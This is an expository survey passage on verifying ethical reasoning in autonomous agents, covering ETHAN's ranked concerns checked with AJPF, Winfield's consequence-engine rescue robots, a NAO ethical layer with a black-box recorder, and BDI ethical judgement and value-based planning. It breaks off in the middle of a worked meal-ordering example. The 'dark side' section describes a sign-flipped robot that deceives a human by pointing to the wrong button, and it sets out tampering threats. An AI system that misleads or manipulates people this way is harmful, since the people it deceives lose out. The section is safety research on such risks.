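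Grandi and colleagues also offer two ways of comparing plans within a rank. One counts violations, as ETHAN does. The other prefers a plan only if it respects everything its rival respects and more. Suppose one plan breaks the turn-right rule and another breaks two different rules of the same rank. Counting favours the first plan, while the stricter method ranks neither above the other, because neither respects everything the other does. An aircraft about to hit something has to choose a plan, so counting suits ETHAN better, but it assumes that two concerns of equal rank are interchangeable.

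Because ETHAN ignores all these quantities, nobody has to invent them. Arkin's prototype needed hypothetical figures for the effects of weapons and the value of targets, whereas ETHAN needs a short ranked list that a pilot or an aviation authority can read and dispute. Using labels without quantities also reduces the number of cases that a model checker has to search. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a rare emergency, where the ranks are far apart and the dangers are about equally likely, but it would be a poor one for a delivery drone that weighs small risks all day.

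### How AJPF checks the program

The team verified its agent with MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages), which has two parts. One is a toolkit for using Java to write interpreters, the programs that run agent code. The other is AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which extends Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs.

A Java program normally runs on a virtual machine, software that carries out its instructions one after another. Java PathFinder uses a virtual machine that can also return to an earlier state. Suppose that the simulated surroundings may or may not send the agent the percept "intruder ahead". When the program reaches this choice, the machine saves its state and follows the run in which the percept arrives, then later returns to the saved state and follows the run in which it does not. By repeating this at every choice, the machine takes the agent's program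 through every combination of percepts, while AJPF checks each run against the property.

AJPF checks the agent's actual code, so nobody has to write a separate model of the agent that might not match it. Dennis and colleagues concede in their account of the general method that checking a program this way is typically much slower than checking a model. But the checking happens before the agent goes into service and, as Luckcuck and colleagues point out, does not affect the agent's performance.

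The method does find real errors. When Fisher and colleagues tried to prove that their satellite would always return to its path, the proof failed. They discovered that if the satellite received a message to move elsewhere while it was planning its way back, it could try to go to two places at once.

### What the team proved

To check the intruder scenario, Dennis and colleagues let the intruder appear or vanish at any moment, so that each plan might succeed or fail and AJPF would explore every order in which the agent might try the plans. They also made the agent record, as beliefs, which plans it had tried and which concerns its current plan might violate. In the properties below, φ₁ is the turn-right rule, φ₂ the 500-foot rule, φ₃ a collision with objects on the ground and φ₄ a collision with an aircraft.

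| Property | In words: at every moment, if the agent believes its chosen plan may violate … |
|---|---|
| □(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄])) | the turn-right rule, it believes every untried plan may violate at least one of the four concerns |
| □(B concern(φ₂) → B others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄])) | the 500-foot rule, it believes every untried plan may violate that rule or risk a collision |
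| □(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄])) | the concern about ground objects, it believes every untried plan risks a collision with ground objects or an aircraft |
| □(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄])) | the concern about aircraft, it believes every untried plan risks a collision with an aircraft |

All four properties held. AJPF explored 54 states for each one and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer with 4 GB of memory.

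Together, the four tests show that the agent never accepts a grave risk while it has an untried plan with only lesser risks, but not that it always picks the best plan. Suppose a faulty agent, after its left turn had failed, tried the emergency landing before returning to base. The landing is the worse choice because it carries the same risk of hitting an aircraft and two more risks. The agent would still pass all four tests, because returning to base, the untried plan, may violate φ₄, and φ₄ is on every list. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can settle whether the agent always takes the most ethical option.

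They call the work preliminary and leave open how well it scales. They are also unhappy about adding beliefs to the agent only for verification, since beliefs can change what a BDI program does.

Dennis describes a later check in which the plans had labels but no content, and AJPF went through every combination of violated concerns. This tests the ordering itself rather than one emergency. In another later check, which Dennis and Fisher also describe, the plans and their labels stayed fixed while AJPF varied which of four landing sites were available. The aircraft landed on a public road only when it had no empty field. This result shows a designer that the chosen ranking leads to sensible decisions in a case where people agree on the answer.

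Work of this kind continues. According to *Formal Raising*, Ghosh and Smith have used model checking on an unmanned aircraft whose possible actions they class as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Their method also covers changing surroundings and groups of agents.

### Proof without a search

In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, Mermet and Simon (2016) put the ranking in the property to be proved, so the agent need not contain it. In their terms, a moral rule limits what an agent may do in certain circumstances, and an ethical rule states which moral rule takes priority when two conflict. They convert both kinds of rule into invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. With two moral rules, the agent must obey the higher-ranked rule whenever it applies, and the lower-ranked one when only that one applies. If both apply, the agent must choose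 an action that satisfies both, if one exists.

In the main example, an agent has to tell a colleague, A, why it cannot make a meeting. Not hurting A ranks above telling the truth. There are four possible reasons: the agent has a date with A's wife, it is ill, A is bad at organising meetings, or it has had an accident in a borrowed car. Hearing about the date or the bad organising would hurt A. The resulting invariant allows the agent to lie when the true reason is one of those two, and it must then claim illness or the accident. If it is ill, it has to say so, because the truth hurts nobody.

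Mermet and Simon use their own method, GDT4MAS, to prove that an agent maintains its invariants. It describes the agent's behaviour as a tree of goals and subgoals and generates many small statements for an automatic theorem prover. The prover does not run through every possible execution, so it avoids the explosion in the number of cases that occurs in model checking. However, a failed proof is harder to interpret than a violation found by AJPF, which returns the offending run. The agent may be at fault, or the prover may be unable to prove a true statement.

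They also worked out the conversion for only two moral rules, each of which limits variables one at a time. A rule that a car on ice must go slower the more sharply it turns would need an extension of the method. But an agent that satisfies such an invariant needs no ethical reasoning while it runs, so it is what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent. Proving that an agent satisfies the invariant would therefore suit the ordinary plans that ETHAN presumes to be ethical.

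### "To the best of its beliefs"

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) can prove that the agent carries out the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs".

Such a proof does not rule out harm caused by false beliefs, as with the patrol robot and its failed sensor. If the planner failed to account for a worker to the left of the runway, the aircraft could turn left and hit the worker without violating any property the team proved.

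If no sensor reported the brake failure, the agent would never contact the planner, because its program has a rule that all is well unless the agent believes the brakes have failed.

The guarantee also covers only "available" plans. For example, the agent could not radio a warning to the other pilot unless the planner suggested it.

So much depends on the planner, which the team replaced with prepared answers. In a working aircraft, the planner would have to predict within seconds how far the aircraft will roll, where the worker will walk and whether the other pilot will stop.

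## Robots that simulate the consequences of their actions, 2014 to 2019

ETHAN needed a planner to predict whom or what each plan might harm, but its designers used prepared answers instead. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, started with prediction. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which they call a consequence engine, so that it could try out each possible action before taking one. Their robot was not a BDI agent, but Dennis and Fisher soon helped to rebuild its ethical reasoning in a form that AJPF could check. By 2019 the two groups had a humanoid robot whose ethical reasoner was a BDI agent.

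### How the consequence engine works

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can also work without it. For each action the robot could take, the engine simulates the next few seconds, starting from the current position and heading of everything that moves. Because it simulates people and other robots too, it can predict that someone will come to harm if the robot does nothing. An evaluator then scores the danger of each action from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), once for the robot and once for the person.

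Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a robot and a person both heading for a hole in the ground, and score a low-speed collision as 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | the person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | the robot bumps into the person |
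| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the person falls into the hole |

The robot chooses its action by a simple rule. If all its options are equally safe for the person, it takes one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the one least dangerous to the person. Here that is "ahead right", so the robot deliberately bumps into the person to keep them out of the hole.

This is close to the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) calls the robot "minimally ethical" and does not expect an ethicist to accept it as ethical in any formal sense. He argues for judging actions by their consequences partly on practical grounds. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, he writes that a simulator can estimate consequences, but that it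 is much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue.

The logic has a gap as written. Suppose the person is standing safely to one side, and only "ahead right" would affect them. The person is then not equally safe under every action, so the second rule applies. It accepts every action that leaves the person unharmed, including "straight ahead", which takes the robot into the hole.

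### Rescues and a dilemma

For the trials, Winfield and colleagues used e-pucks, simple wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Robot A had the consequence engine and access to the hole's location. Robot H, which stood in for a human, drove straight ahead and steered away from obstacles but could not detect the hole. A camera system tracked the robots, and a laptop ran the simulations.

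Robot A had half a second to finish each round of predictions. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each round allowed roughly 300 simulated seconds, or thirty futures of ten seconds each. The team therefore laid a grid of thirty points over the area around the hole and the goal, and treated a move to each point as one possible action. The program scored each point by how near it was to the goal, adjusted the score for danger to any robot, and added a bonus for moving towards a robot in trouble. It used these scores instead of applying the two rules directly.

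In the first trial, robot A was alone and steered round the hole every time. In the second, robot H headed for the hole, and A left its route and drove into H's path. H's obstacle avoidance then turned H aside. Winfield and colleagues report that this worked in every run but don't say how many runs there were.

The third trial added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, A saved at least one stand-in in 19 (about 58%), including 3 (9%) in which it saved both, and saved neither in the other 14. Winfield described one of these failures as "really great dithering". The engine restarted its calculation every half second and gave neither robot priority, so A tried to rescue both and reached neither in time. A did better when small differences in starting position or timing led the engine to detect one danger first.

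Rao and Georgeff gave their agents intentions partly to avoid this kind of constant reconsideration. An agent committed to saving H would have kept trying until it succeeded or could no longer succeed. But the constant recalculation also helped robot A, because its simulator assumed that H would travel in a straight line. H never quite did, and each new calculation corrected the error.

Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a fair reason not to rank one person above another, but it doesn't justify the dithering. A random choice would have favoured neither robot and would probably have saved one of them more often.

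### Rebuilding the engine for verification

These trials could not show that the robot would always choose the most ethical action. The original program was also hard to verify because it mixed ethical reasoning with ordinary action selection. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) therefore rewrote the program in a small declarative language, in which the programmer states what counts as a good choice and the interpreter works out the steps. They built the prototype in less than a week.

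The programmer supplies two things: an order of priority among types of actor, such as humans before robots, and a number for the severity of each outcome. The engine first asks a simulator for the outcomes of every available action. Let A be the set of available actions and S(h, a) the total severity of what action a would do to actors of type h. For the first type in the order, the engine keeps only the actions

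{ a ∈ A : S(h, a) ≤ S(h, a′) for every a′ ∈ A }

It keeps the actions with the lowest total, then filters those in the same way for the next type. Finally, a separate function picks the remaining action that brings the robot closest to its goal.

This closes the gap in the original logic. When the person is standing safely to one side, the first filter removes "ahead right" and the second removes "straight ahead" because it would endanger the robot.

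The new version never trades harm to humans against harm to robots, but it adds up harms within each type. With the 2014 scores, three people who each suffer a low-speed collision total 12, which is worse than one person's fatal fall at 10. ETHAN would rank those harms the other way if its policy listed a fatal fall as graver than a collision. Conversely, Dennis and colleagues mention that their language cannot let a disaster for the robot outweigh a trivial harm to a human, so the robot could not move slightly too close to someone to avoid its own destruction. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it may lead the robot into a position where every later option is bad.

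### A grid, a proof and a probability

AJPF can search only a finite number of states, so the team replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot and two humans began on one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The team proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that both humans always stayed out of the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. For each human, they did prove that the person never falls into the hole if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

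This holds for both humans, which is surprising because the robot should sometimes have to abandon one to save the other. Dennis and colleagues attribute the result to the layout. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, near its goal. Whenever both humans then moved at once, the hole blocked the robot's path to human 2, so the safe-path condition failed and the property held whatever happened to human 2.

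AJPF reports whether a property can fail but not how often, so the team exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. According to PRISM, human 1 never falls into the hole and human 2 falls in with probability 0.71875. The robot in the model therefore always saves at least one person and saves both about 28% of the time. The e-puck had saved at least one 58% of the time and both 9% of the time.

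The two sets of figures differ because the robot in the grid can cross the whole arena in one step, so it has no time to dither on the way, and because the humans in the grid move at random instead of driving steadily forward. The probabilities are exact for the grid but are not predictions of how well the physical robot will do.

A further check left out the grid. The team gave the engine four abstract actions and had AJPF assign each one any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. This gave 16 combinations per action and 65,536 in all. They had to store the predictions and choices as beliefs so that the properties could refer to them. They proved that the engine selects an action that puts a human in the hole only if every other action would too, and that it selects an action that puts the robot in the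 hole only if every alternative would put the robot or a human in the hole or cause a human to collide with something.

This result is more useful because it holds for any surroundings where the simulator predicts those outcomes. But it applies to the rebuilt engine, not the program that drove the e-puck.

### A layer that proposes its own actions

In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues combined the reasoning with a physical robot in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. The e-puck could choose a rescue because its controller had listed every point on the grid as a possible action, which is feasible only in a small arena. Winfield and Vanderelst's intermediate design, in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used internal simulations rather than verified logic. It combined its predictions for each option into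 a single number, which Bremner and colleagues found difficult to explain and verify.

Their robot has an ordinary controller with three levels. The top level sets goals, the middle one breaks each goal into tasks, and the bottom one turns tasks into movements. The ethical layer sits between tasks and movements and has four modules:

- The simulation module predicts what will happen if the robot carries out each task.
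- The ethical decision module, a BDI agent, compares the predictions and selects a task.
- The planner module invents further tasks when none of the controller's own is good enough.
- The ethical black box records what the other three do.

Suppose a person is walking towards a dangerous object. The controller generates two tasks, going to object A or object B, and the simulation shows that the person ends up too close to danger either way. The decision module then calls the planner, which picks the earliest point on the person's expected path that the robot can reach in time, and two more points at equal distances further on. The simulation module tests these as well, and the decision module chooses among all five tasks, so the layer can start a rescue that the controller did not generate.

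The simulation assumes that people always walk in a straight line towards some object, do not know which objects are dangerous, and will stop if the robot comes within half a metre. The planner's three points are a rule of thumb that suits this situation, but Bremner and colleagues concede that it would not generalise well.

### Asimov's laws as a list of comparisons

The decision module needed a code of ethics, and the team chose Asimov's laws because they are familiar and simple. The team acknowledged that the laws have defects, including that they do not say what to do when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. The 2019 experiments used a single stand-in for a human, so the e-puck's dilemma did not arise.

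To compare two tasks, the agent works down a list and stops at the first difference:

1. Which task keeps the person further from danger? (first law: protect humans)
2. Which takes the robot closer to where a human has ordered it to go? (second law: obey)
3. Which keeps the robot further from danger? (third law: protect itself)
4. If the person is still far from danger, which task gives the robot longer to wait at the meeting point? If the person is close to danger, which needs less walking?

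The team added the fourth step themselves. A longer wait allows for errors in the predictions, and a shorter walk makes the robot less likely to fall.

Each of the first three comparisons has a threshold. If both tasks keep the person at least 1.5 metres from danger, for example, the agent treats them as equal and moves on to the second law. Without thresholds, a centimetre's difference in a sensor reading could override an order. But thresholds help only when both tasks meet them. If one task would leave the person 1.40 metres from danger and another 1.41, the agent must choose the second task, even if it endangers the robot or disobeys a human order.

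Bremner and colleagues wrote the agent with BDIPython, their own library for BDI programming in Python, a language that many roboticists already use. The agent has beliefs and guarded rules but no goals because, they explain, the module exists to evaluate tasks and has no outcome of its own to achieve.

### Five experiments with humanoid robots

The team tested the layer on a NAO, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall, with a second NAO playing the part of the human. They placed a dangerous object and a safe one in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. The ethical robot walked at about 4 centimetres a second, twice as fast as the other, and re-evaluated its choice about once a second.

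| Experiment | The "human" | The ethical robot's objective | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | stands still | the dangerous object, as its own goal | went to the safe object |
| Obedience | stands still | the dangerous object, on a human's order | went to the dangerous object |
| Rescue | walks towards the dangerous object | the safe object, as its own goal | stopped the human, then went to the safe object |
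| Rescue and obey | walks towards the dangerous object | the dangerous object, on a human's order | stopped the human first, then obeyed |
| Rescue with the fourth step | walks towards the dangerous object | the safe object, as its own goal | met the human further along the path, then went to the safe object |

In the third experiment, three of the five tasks would have let the human come too close to danger. The other two, the first and second meeting points, would have put the robot closer to danger than its threshold allowed. The robot chose the first because it was less dangerous. It had misjudged the walking times and arrived from the side instead of the front, but it still stopped the human because it recalculated on the way.

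In the last experiment the robot chose the second meeting point, which gave it longer to wait, and this time it met the human on the path. Besides adding the fourth step, the team had lowered the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre, so that both meeting points counted as safe for the robot. With the old thresholds, the third law would have decided between them before the agent reached the fourth step. Bremner and colleagues point out that the choice of thresholds is therefore part of the robot's ethics.

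They report one trial of each experiment, which they describe as representative of several with the same settings, and give no success rates. The trials therefore show that the mechanism can work, but not how reliably. The rescues also depended on a "human" that always stopped when the robot came near, whereas a real person might walk round it.

### The ethical black box

Winfield and Marina Jirotka had earlier proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Bremner and colleagues built a version of it. They argue that sensor readings alone are not enough, because an investigator also needs to know how the robot got from those readings to its decision. Their recorder therefore stores, with timestamps, the robots' positions, the tasks under consideration, every score, the agent's beliefs, the rule it used and the result of each comparison.

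The team used these logs to reconstruct the decisions in all five experiments. In the obedience trial, the log recorded that the robot believed it had an order, that only the dangerous object met the order, and that the agent never compared how much danger each option posed to the robot. A single combined score would not have shown this. Some cars already record data, but their manufacturers have let only their own experts see it. Bremner and colleagues want outsiders to have access too.

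### What the 2019 proof covers

The robot runs Python but AJPF works on Java, so the team wrote software that automatically translates the agent's rules into a model AJPF can explore. This is less direct than checking the program itself, as AJPF does with ETHAN. The translation works only if programmers keep to a restricted style of Python.

AJPF did not simulate any walking. It supplied every possible result for each comparison, such as "task 1 is better for the human", "task 2 is better" or "neither", and checked which task the agent chose. The team verified three properties for the case in which a human has given an order. In words, if the agent chooses task 1, then at every moment:

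- task 2 is not safer for the human;
- if task 2 would follow the order better, then task 1 is safer for the human;
- if task 2 would be safer for the robot, then task 1 is either safer for the human or follows the order better.

The printed formulas do not quite match the team's explanation. The first two use the same symbol with opposite meanings, and the third compares the wrong dangers.

With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, the team gave up after a week. A related check, that the agent always chooses a task, failed quickly because AJPF had supplied contradictory comparisons, in which task 1 was better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. The agent could find no best task, so it chose none.

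Real distances cannot form a cycle like this, so the team set AJPF to ignore such cases. That cut the model to 1,708,076 states, and all the properties held. Each of the three proofs took between 64 and 77 hours.

Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks enough for the proof because the planner adds three, but the agent compared five in the rescue experiments. This gap is probably harmless, because the agent chooses a task only if it beats each of the others individually, and a short argument by hand could extend the result to any number of tasks. More importantly, the proof covers the rules for choosing a task but not the rule that calls the planner. If that rule failed, the robot might never consider a rescue and would still satisfy all three properties.

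All of the agent's information about danger comes from the simulator, which models people as unaware of what is dangerous. If an electrician walked up to a sparking fuse box to switch it off, the simulator would predict an accident and the robot would step in front of the electrician. Ordering the robot to move aside would not help, because the first law outranks the second. The robot would make the situation worse, even though its behaviour would be exactly what the team proved.

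A more detailed simulation of people might prevent this mistake. But Dennis and Fisher argue that simulating movements cannot reveal every kind of harm. Such a simulation can predict a collision, but not whether the robot is interfering with someone's freedom to choose, or whether a family member would mind a nurse knowing something. They conclude that a robot needs sources of evidence besides a simulator.

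### Turning an ethical robot against people

A robot that can predict what will harm someone also has the information it would need to harm them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) tested how much they would have to change a helpful robot to make it harm someone.

The test was based on the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. Two NAO robots played in an arena with two buttons, one right and one wrong. The first robot played the human, who did not know which button was right and walked towards one of them. The second robot played the human's assistant and knew which button was right. It could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button, and it predicted that the human would go wherever it pointed.

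The assistant scored each predicted outcome by how far a player finished from the wrong button. If d is that distance in metres, the score is

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This value is about 0.08 at the wrong button and close to 1 a metre away. The program calculated one score for the human, q_h, and one for the assistant, q_e, and a single line determined how it used them.

| Line in the program | Type of robot | If the human heads for the right button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
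|---|---|---|---|
| q = q_h | ethical | does nothing | points to the right button |
| q = q_e | competitive | goes to the right button itself and blocks the human | goes to the right button and leaves the human to lose |
| q = −q_h | aggressive | points to the wrong button | does nothing |

Vanderelst and Winfield ran each combination three times. They say the result is hardly surprising, since helping and harming someone require the same predictions. The robot that makes the human lose differs from the one that helps the human win only by the minus sign in the last row.

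They worry that this could happen outside a laboratory in three ways. A dishonest manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits customers, a user or technician could choose bad settings, or a hacker could alter the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Standards and the fear of scandal might restrain manufacturers, and fixed settings would deal with careless users. They suggest guarding against hackers with encryption, or by making the robot confirm its rules with a secure server and switch off its ethics if the check fails, but they doubt that either would stop a determined attacker. They conclude that the risk casts serious doubt on the wisdom of giving ethical decision-making to safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield says that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed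 the risks.

The experiment supports only part of this argument. It shows that the change is easy for someone who can already rewrite the program, but such a person could also make an ordinary driverless car hit people. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that an ethical robot is far easier to turn into a weapon than an ordinary one, because its behaviour depends on a few rules, but they did not test this. Their argument is more convincing for subtle harm. The aggressive assistant got the human to comply by pointing, which it could do only because its program predicted how the human would respond to advice.

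Clear rules may also make tampering easier to notice. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues accept that people could use the paper's methods to program unethical behaviour, but argue that transparent encodings make it harder to develop and deploy a deliberately unethical system.

Reversing the 2019 robot's first comparison would make it choose the task that puts the person in most danger, so it is no harder to corrupt than the shell-game assistant. But an inspector could read the reversed rule, the black box would record its effects, and the first of the three proofs would fail. These safeguards would be most useful against a manufacturer whose products outsiders can inspect before sale. They would give much less protection against a hacker who changes the rules afterwards, unless something checks the installed program each time the robot starts.

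## Values and ethical judgement inside the agent, 2016 to 2017

ETHAN and the consequence engine both settle ethical conflicts with a fixed ranking, either of harms or of those who might suffer them. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) described a BDI agent that first works out which actions are moral, then decides how to reconcile morality with its desires. It stores both parts of this reasoning as data, so it can also use another agent's data to judge that agent's conduct. In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017) gave BDI agents numerical values, such as health and wealth, that rise and fall with the plans the agents choose.

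### The good and the right

Cointe and colleagues define a theory of the good as a set of moral values and rules for telling good behaviour from bad, and a theory of the right as a set of criteria for recognising a fair, or at least acceptable, option. In their example, a starving orphan steals an apple. The theft may be immoral under a theory of the good but still acceptable under a theory of the right.

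The agent applies the two theories in the last two of four steps:

1. It turns what it perceives into beliefs and updates its desires.
2. It works out which actions are possible, given its beliefs, and which are desirable, either in themselves or for their results.
3. It judges which actions are moral, using value supports and moral rules.
4. It tests the actions against its ethical principles and picks the rightful one.

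A value support links an action in a given situation to a value. For example,

⟨⟨give(a), {poor(a)}⟩, generosity⟩

means that giving to agent a supports generosity if a is poor. A moral rule attaches a verdict to an action or a value in a situation. One rule might condemn the killing of any human, for example, while another rates honesty towards a liar as "quite good". An ethical principle is a function that accepts or rejects an action according to whether it is possible, desired and moral. The agent ranks its principles and chooses an action that satisfies the highest-ranked principle it can.

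### Robin Hood's choice

In the main example, Robin Hood believes that Paul is poor and that Prince John and Peter are rich. He wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich. Giving is generous under one value support, and generosity to a poor person is moral under a moral rule, so the only moral action open to Robin Hood is giving money to Paul.

*Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) explains in words the six principles that Robin ranks. The first accepts only actions that are both desired and moral. The second accepts moral actions that he has no wish to do, provided they do not go against his desires. The third accepts desired actions that are not immoral, and the fifth accepts anything that is neither immoral nor unwanted. All six require the action to be possible.

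| Action | Desired? | Moral? | Highest principle satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | no | yes | second |
| Steal from Prince John | yes | no verdict | third |
| Court Marian | yes | no verdict | third |
| Wait | no | no verdict | fifth |

No action satisfies the first principle, so Robin follows the second and gives to Paul. If he ranked the third principle above the second, he would steal or go courting instead, though his opinion of what is moral would be the same. The two theories separate decisions that ETHAN's ranking combines in one step.

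If Paul were not poor, stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian would all tie on the third principle. The program would classify all three as rightful, because Robin has no moral rule against robbing the rich.

Cointe and colleagues define a dilemma as a choice that a principle cannot settle, and use lower-ranked principles to break ties. In their example, an old philosophical case, a fugitive is hiding in a man's house. A killer comes to the door and threatens the man to make him say where the fugitive is. The man can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. His moral rules are to prevent murder and not to lie.

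The man's preferred principle is the doctrine of double effect, which permits some acts with bad side effects. The act itself must not be bad, the harm must be neither intended nor the means to the good result, and there must be a sufficiently grave reason. According to Cointe and colleagues, lying fails this test, but telling the truth and refusing both pass, so by this principle alone giving up the fugitive would be as right as refusing. The next principle breaks the tie by ruling out anything that a moral rule forbids. Only refusing passes, so the man refuses.

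The example shows how the ranking works, but the hard part is deciding whether the man's own safety is a serious enough reason to betray his guest. Cointe and colleagues give the answer without showing how a program would reach it. They also concede that their principles need more precise definitions.

### Judging another agent

To judge Little John, Robin Hood runs the same process and checks whether Little John's action is among the approved actions. The result depends on whose information he uses.

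In a blind judgement, Robin uses only his own information. Suppose Little John has given money to Peter. Robin, who thinks Peter is rich, would have given it to Paul, so he judges Little John unethical. In a partially informed judgement, Robin replaces some of his own information with Little John's. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and when Robin reasons from those beliefs, he judges the same gift ethical.

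Robin could instead judge Little John by Little John's own moral rules, much as a patient can judge a doctor by the medical code without being bound by it. Or he could use Little John's principles to see how Little John reconciles morality with desire. A fully informed judgement uses all of Little John's beliefs, desires, rules and principles.

The blind test is harsh because Little John passes only if he does something that Robin would have considered rightful for himself. Little John fails even if he spends the day waiting and harms nobody. The test with full information is too lenient, because it checks only whether agents live up to their own ethics. Prince John would pass if taxing the poor were right by his own rules and principles. *Jugement éthique pour un agent BDI* (2017), a later French account of the model, suggests a more sensible use for full information, checking an agent's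 conduct against the ethics it has publicly declared. The model does not cover how the judge would obtain another agent's beliefs and principles.

### Ethical share trading

In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier tried the process on a simulated stock market, with agents written in the BDI language Jason. Their first experiment had only two ethical agents. The French paper reports a larger one, with 50 agents that traded at random to create activity, 10 that traded only for profit and 10 ethical agents. Each agent started with a random portfolio worth about €500.

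The ethical agents used the same trading strategy as the profit-seekers to decide which trades were desirable, and then applied their ethics. Under this strategy, they bought a share when its short-term average price was above its longer-term average and otherwise sold it. They did the opposite when the price was unusually far from its recent average.

Under the agents' moral rules, trades that supported the environment were moral. The energy company EDF produces nuclear power, which the value supports classed as good for fighting climate change but bad for promoting renewable energy, so trading its shares was both moral and immoral. Legrand, which makes electrical equipment, had a label from the forestry certification scheme FSC, so trading its shares was moral. The agents had no moral view of the other two companies, AB Science and Accor.

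Over ten simulations of 30 minutes each, the ethical agents made these trades:

| Company | Purchases | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| AB Science | 6,242 | 5,928 |
| Accor | 7,665 | 7,349 |
| EDF | 0 | 0 |
| Legrand | 12,948 | 12,284 |

The zeros for EDF follow from the settings, because the agents' principles rejected any trade that was immoral in some respect, even if it was good in others. The agents could not sell EDF shares either, so any agent that received some at the start had to keep them, whereas a human investor who objected to nuclear power would probably want to sell them.

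Nearly half the trades were in Legrand, which fits the agents' preference for moral trades. The paper gives no matching figures for the profit-seekers, who faced the same prices, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to ethics.

The printed program also has a flaw that could weaken the preference. It lets a Legrand trade displace an Accor trade only if the Legrand trade satisfies a higher principle and fails the lower one that the Accor trade satisfies. But any trade that satisfies the higher principle (desired, moral and not immoral) also satisfies the lower one (desired and not immoral). Read literally, the program allows the agent to trade Accor even when a moral trade in Legrand is available.

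The experiment did not measure how much the agents' ethics cost them. Cointe and colleagues say they cannot yet measure this because it would require a realistic trading strategy.

### From judgement to trust

Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Ethics and autonomous agents*, a later report from the same project, had the traders judge one another repeatedly. The judge calculates what share of another agent's trades it considers ethical:

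score = total weight of approved trades / total weight of all trades

The weights can make recent trades matter more, but in the experiment all trades counted equally. A score below 0.4 was rated "improper", one from 0.4 up to 0.6 "neutral" and anything higher "congruent". For example, if the judge approved seven of an agent's ten trades, the score would be 0.7 and the rating "congruent". The judge trusted agents whose rating reached a set threshold.

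The simulation included three groups of ethical agents with different morals. Agents that shared the judge's ethics kept similar scores, and the scores of most others moved slowly towards a level that reflected their behaviour. However, some agents that traded at random stayed at exactly 0 because they dealt only in shares that the judge always condemned, or at a perfect 1 because they dealt only in shares that it always approved.

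Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not account for intentions and cannot identify why one agent disapproves of another. The two agents might differ in their morals, principles or beliefs about the facts. For example, Robin Hood could come to distrust Little John without discovering that they disagree only about who is poor.

### Scoring plans by their effect on values

Cranefield and colleagues wanted an agent that makes consistent choices across unrelated tasks. For example, someone trying to lose weight may reasonably eat cake on their birthday, but it would be better to walk to the shop for it than to drive. The value they place on health then affects how they travel as well as what they eat.

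"No Pizza for You: Value-based Plan Selection in BDI Agents" (2017) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that people share a basic set of values but prioritise them differently. In the paper's example, a robot orders meals for an elderly person and considers four values: the person's desire, health, wealth and sustainability. The programmer labels each plan with its effects on these values, such as "Desire: +20".

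Each value v has a current level of satisfaction S(v), which falls over time if nothing restores it, and a fixed target T(v). It also has a salience, sal(v, g), which says how much it matters for the goal g. The agent looks for the plans that make this total as small as possible:

Σ sal(v, g) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

Here S(v) is the level after the plans take effect. A value at or above its target adds nothing. Because the formula squares each shortfall, a gap of 40 counts four times as much as a gap of 20.

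The agent has to score its plans together, because choosing pizza now means fetching it later, and the agent can walk to the shop only if the shop is local and the weather is good. Software therefore translates the whole tree of goals and plans into constraints, and a separate solver finds the best route through the tree. Extra guards on the plans then make the agent follow that route. The solver took about 0.23 seconds for the meal example.

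In the published case, the four values stand at 110, 50, 80 and 20, with targets of 100 and equal salience. Cranefield and colleagues report that pizza from the local shop is the best choice, but their printed formula gives a different answer, as the first column of scores shows (lower is better).

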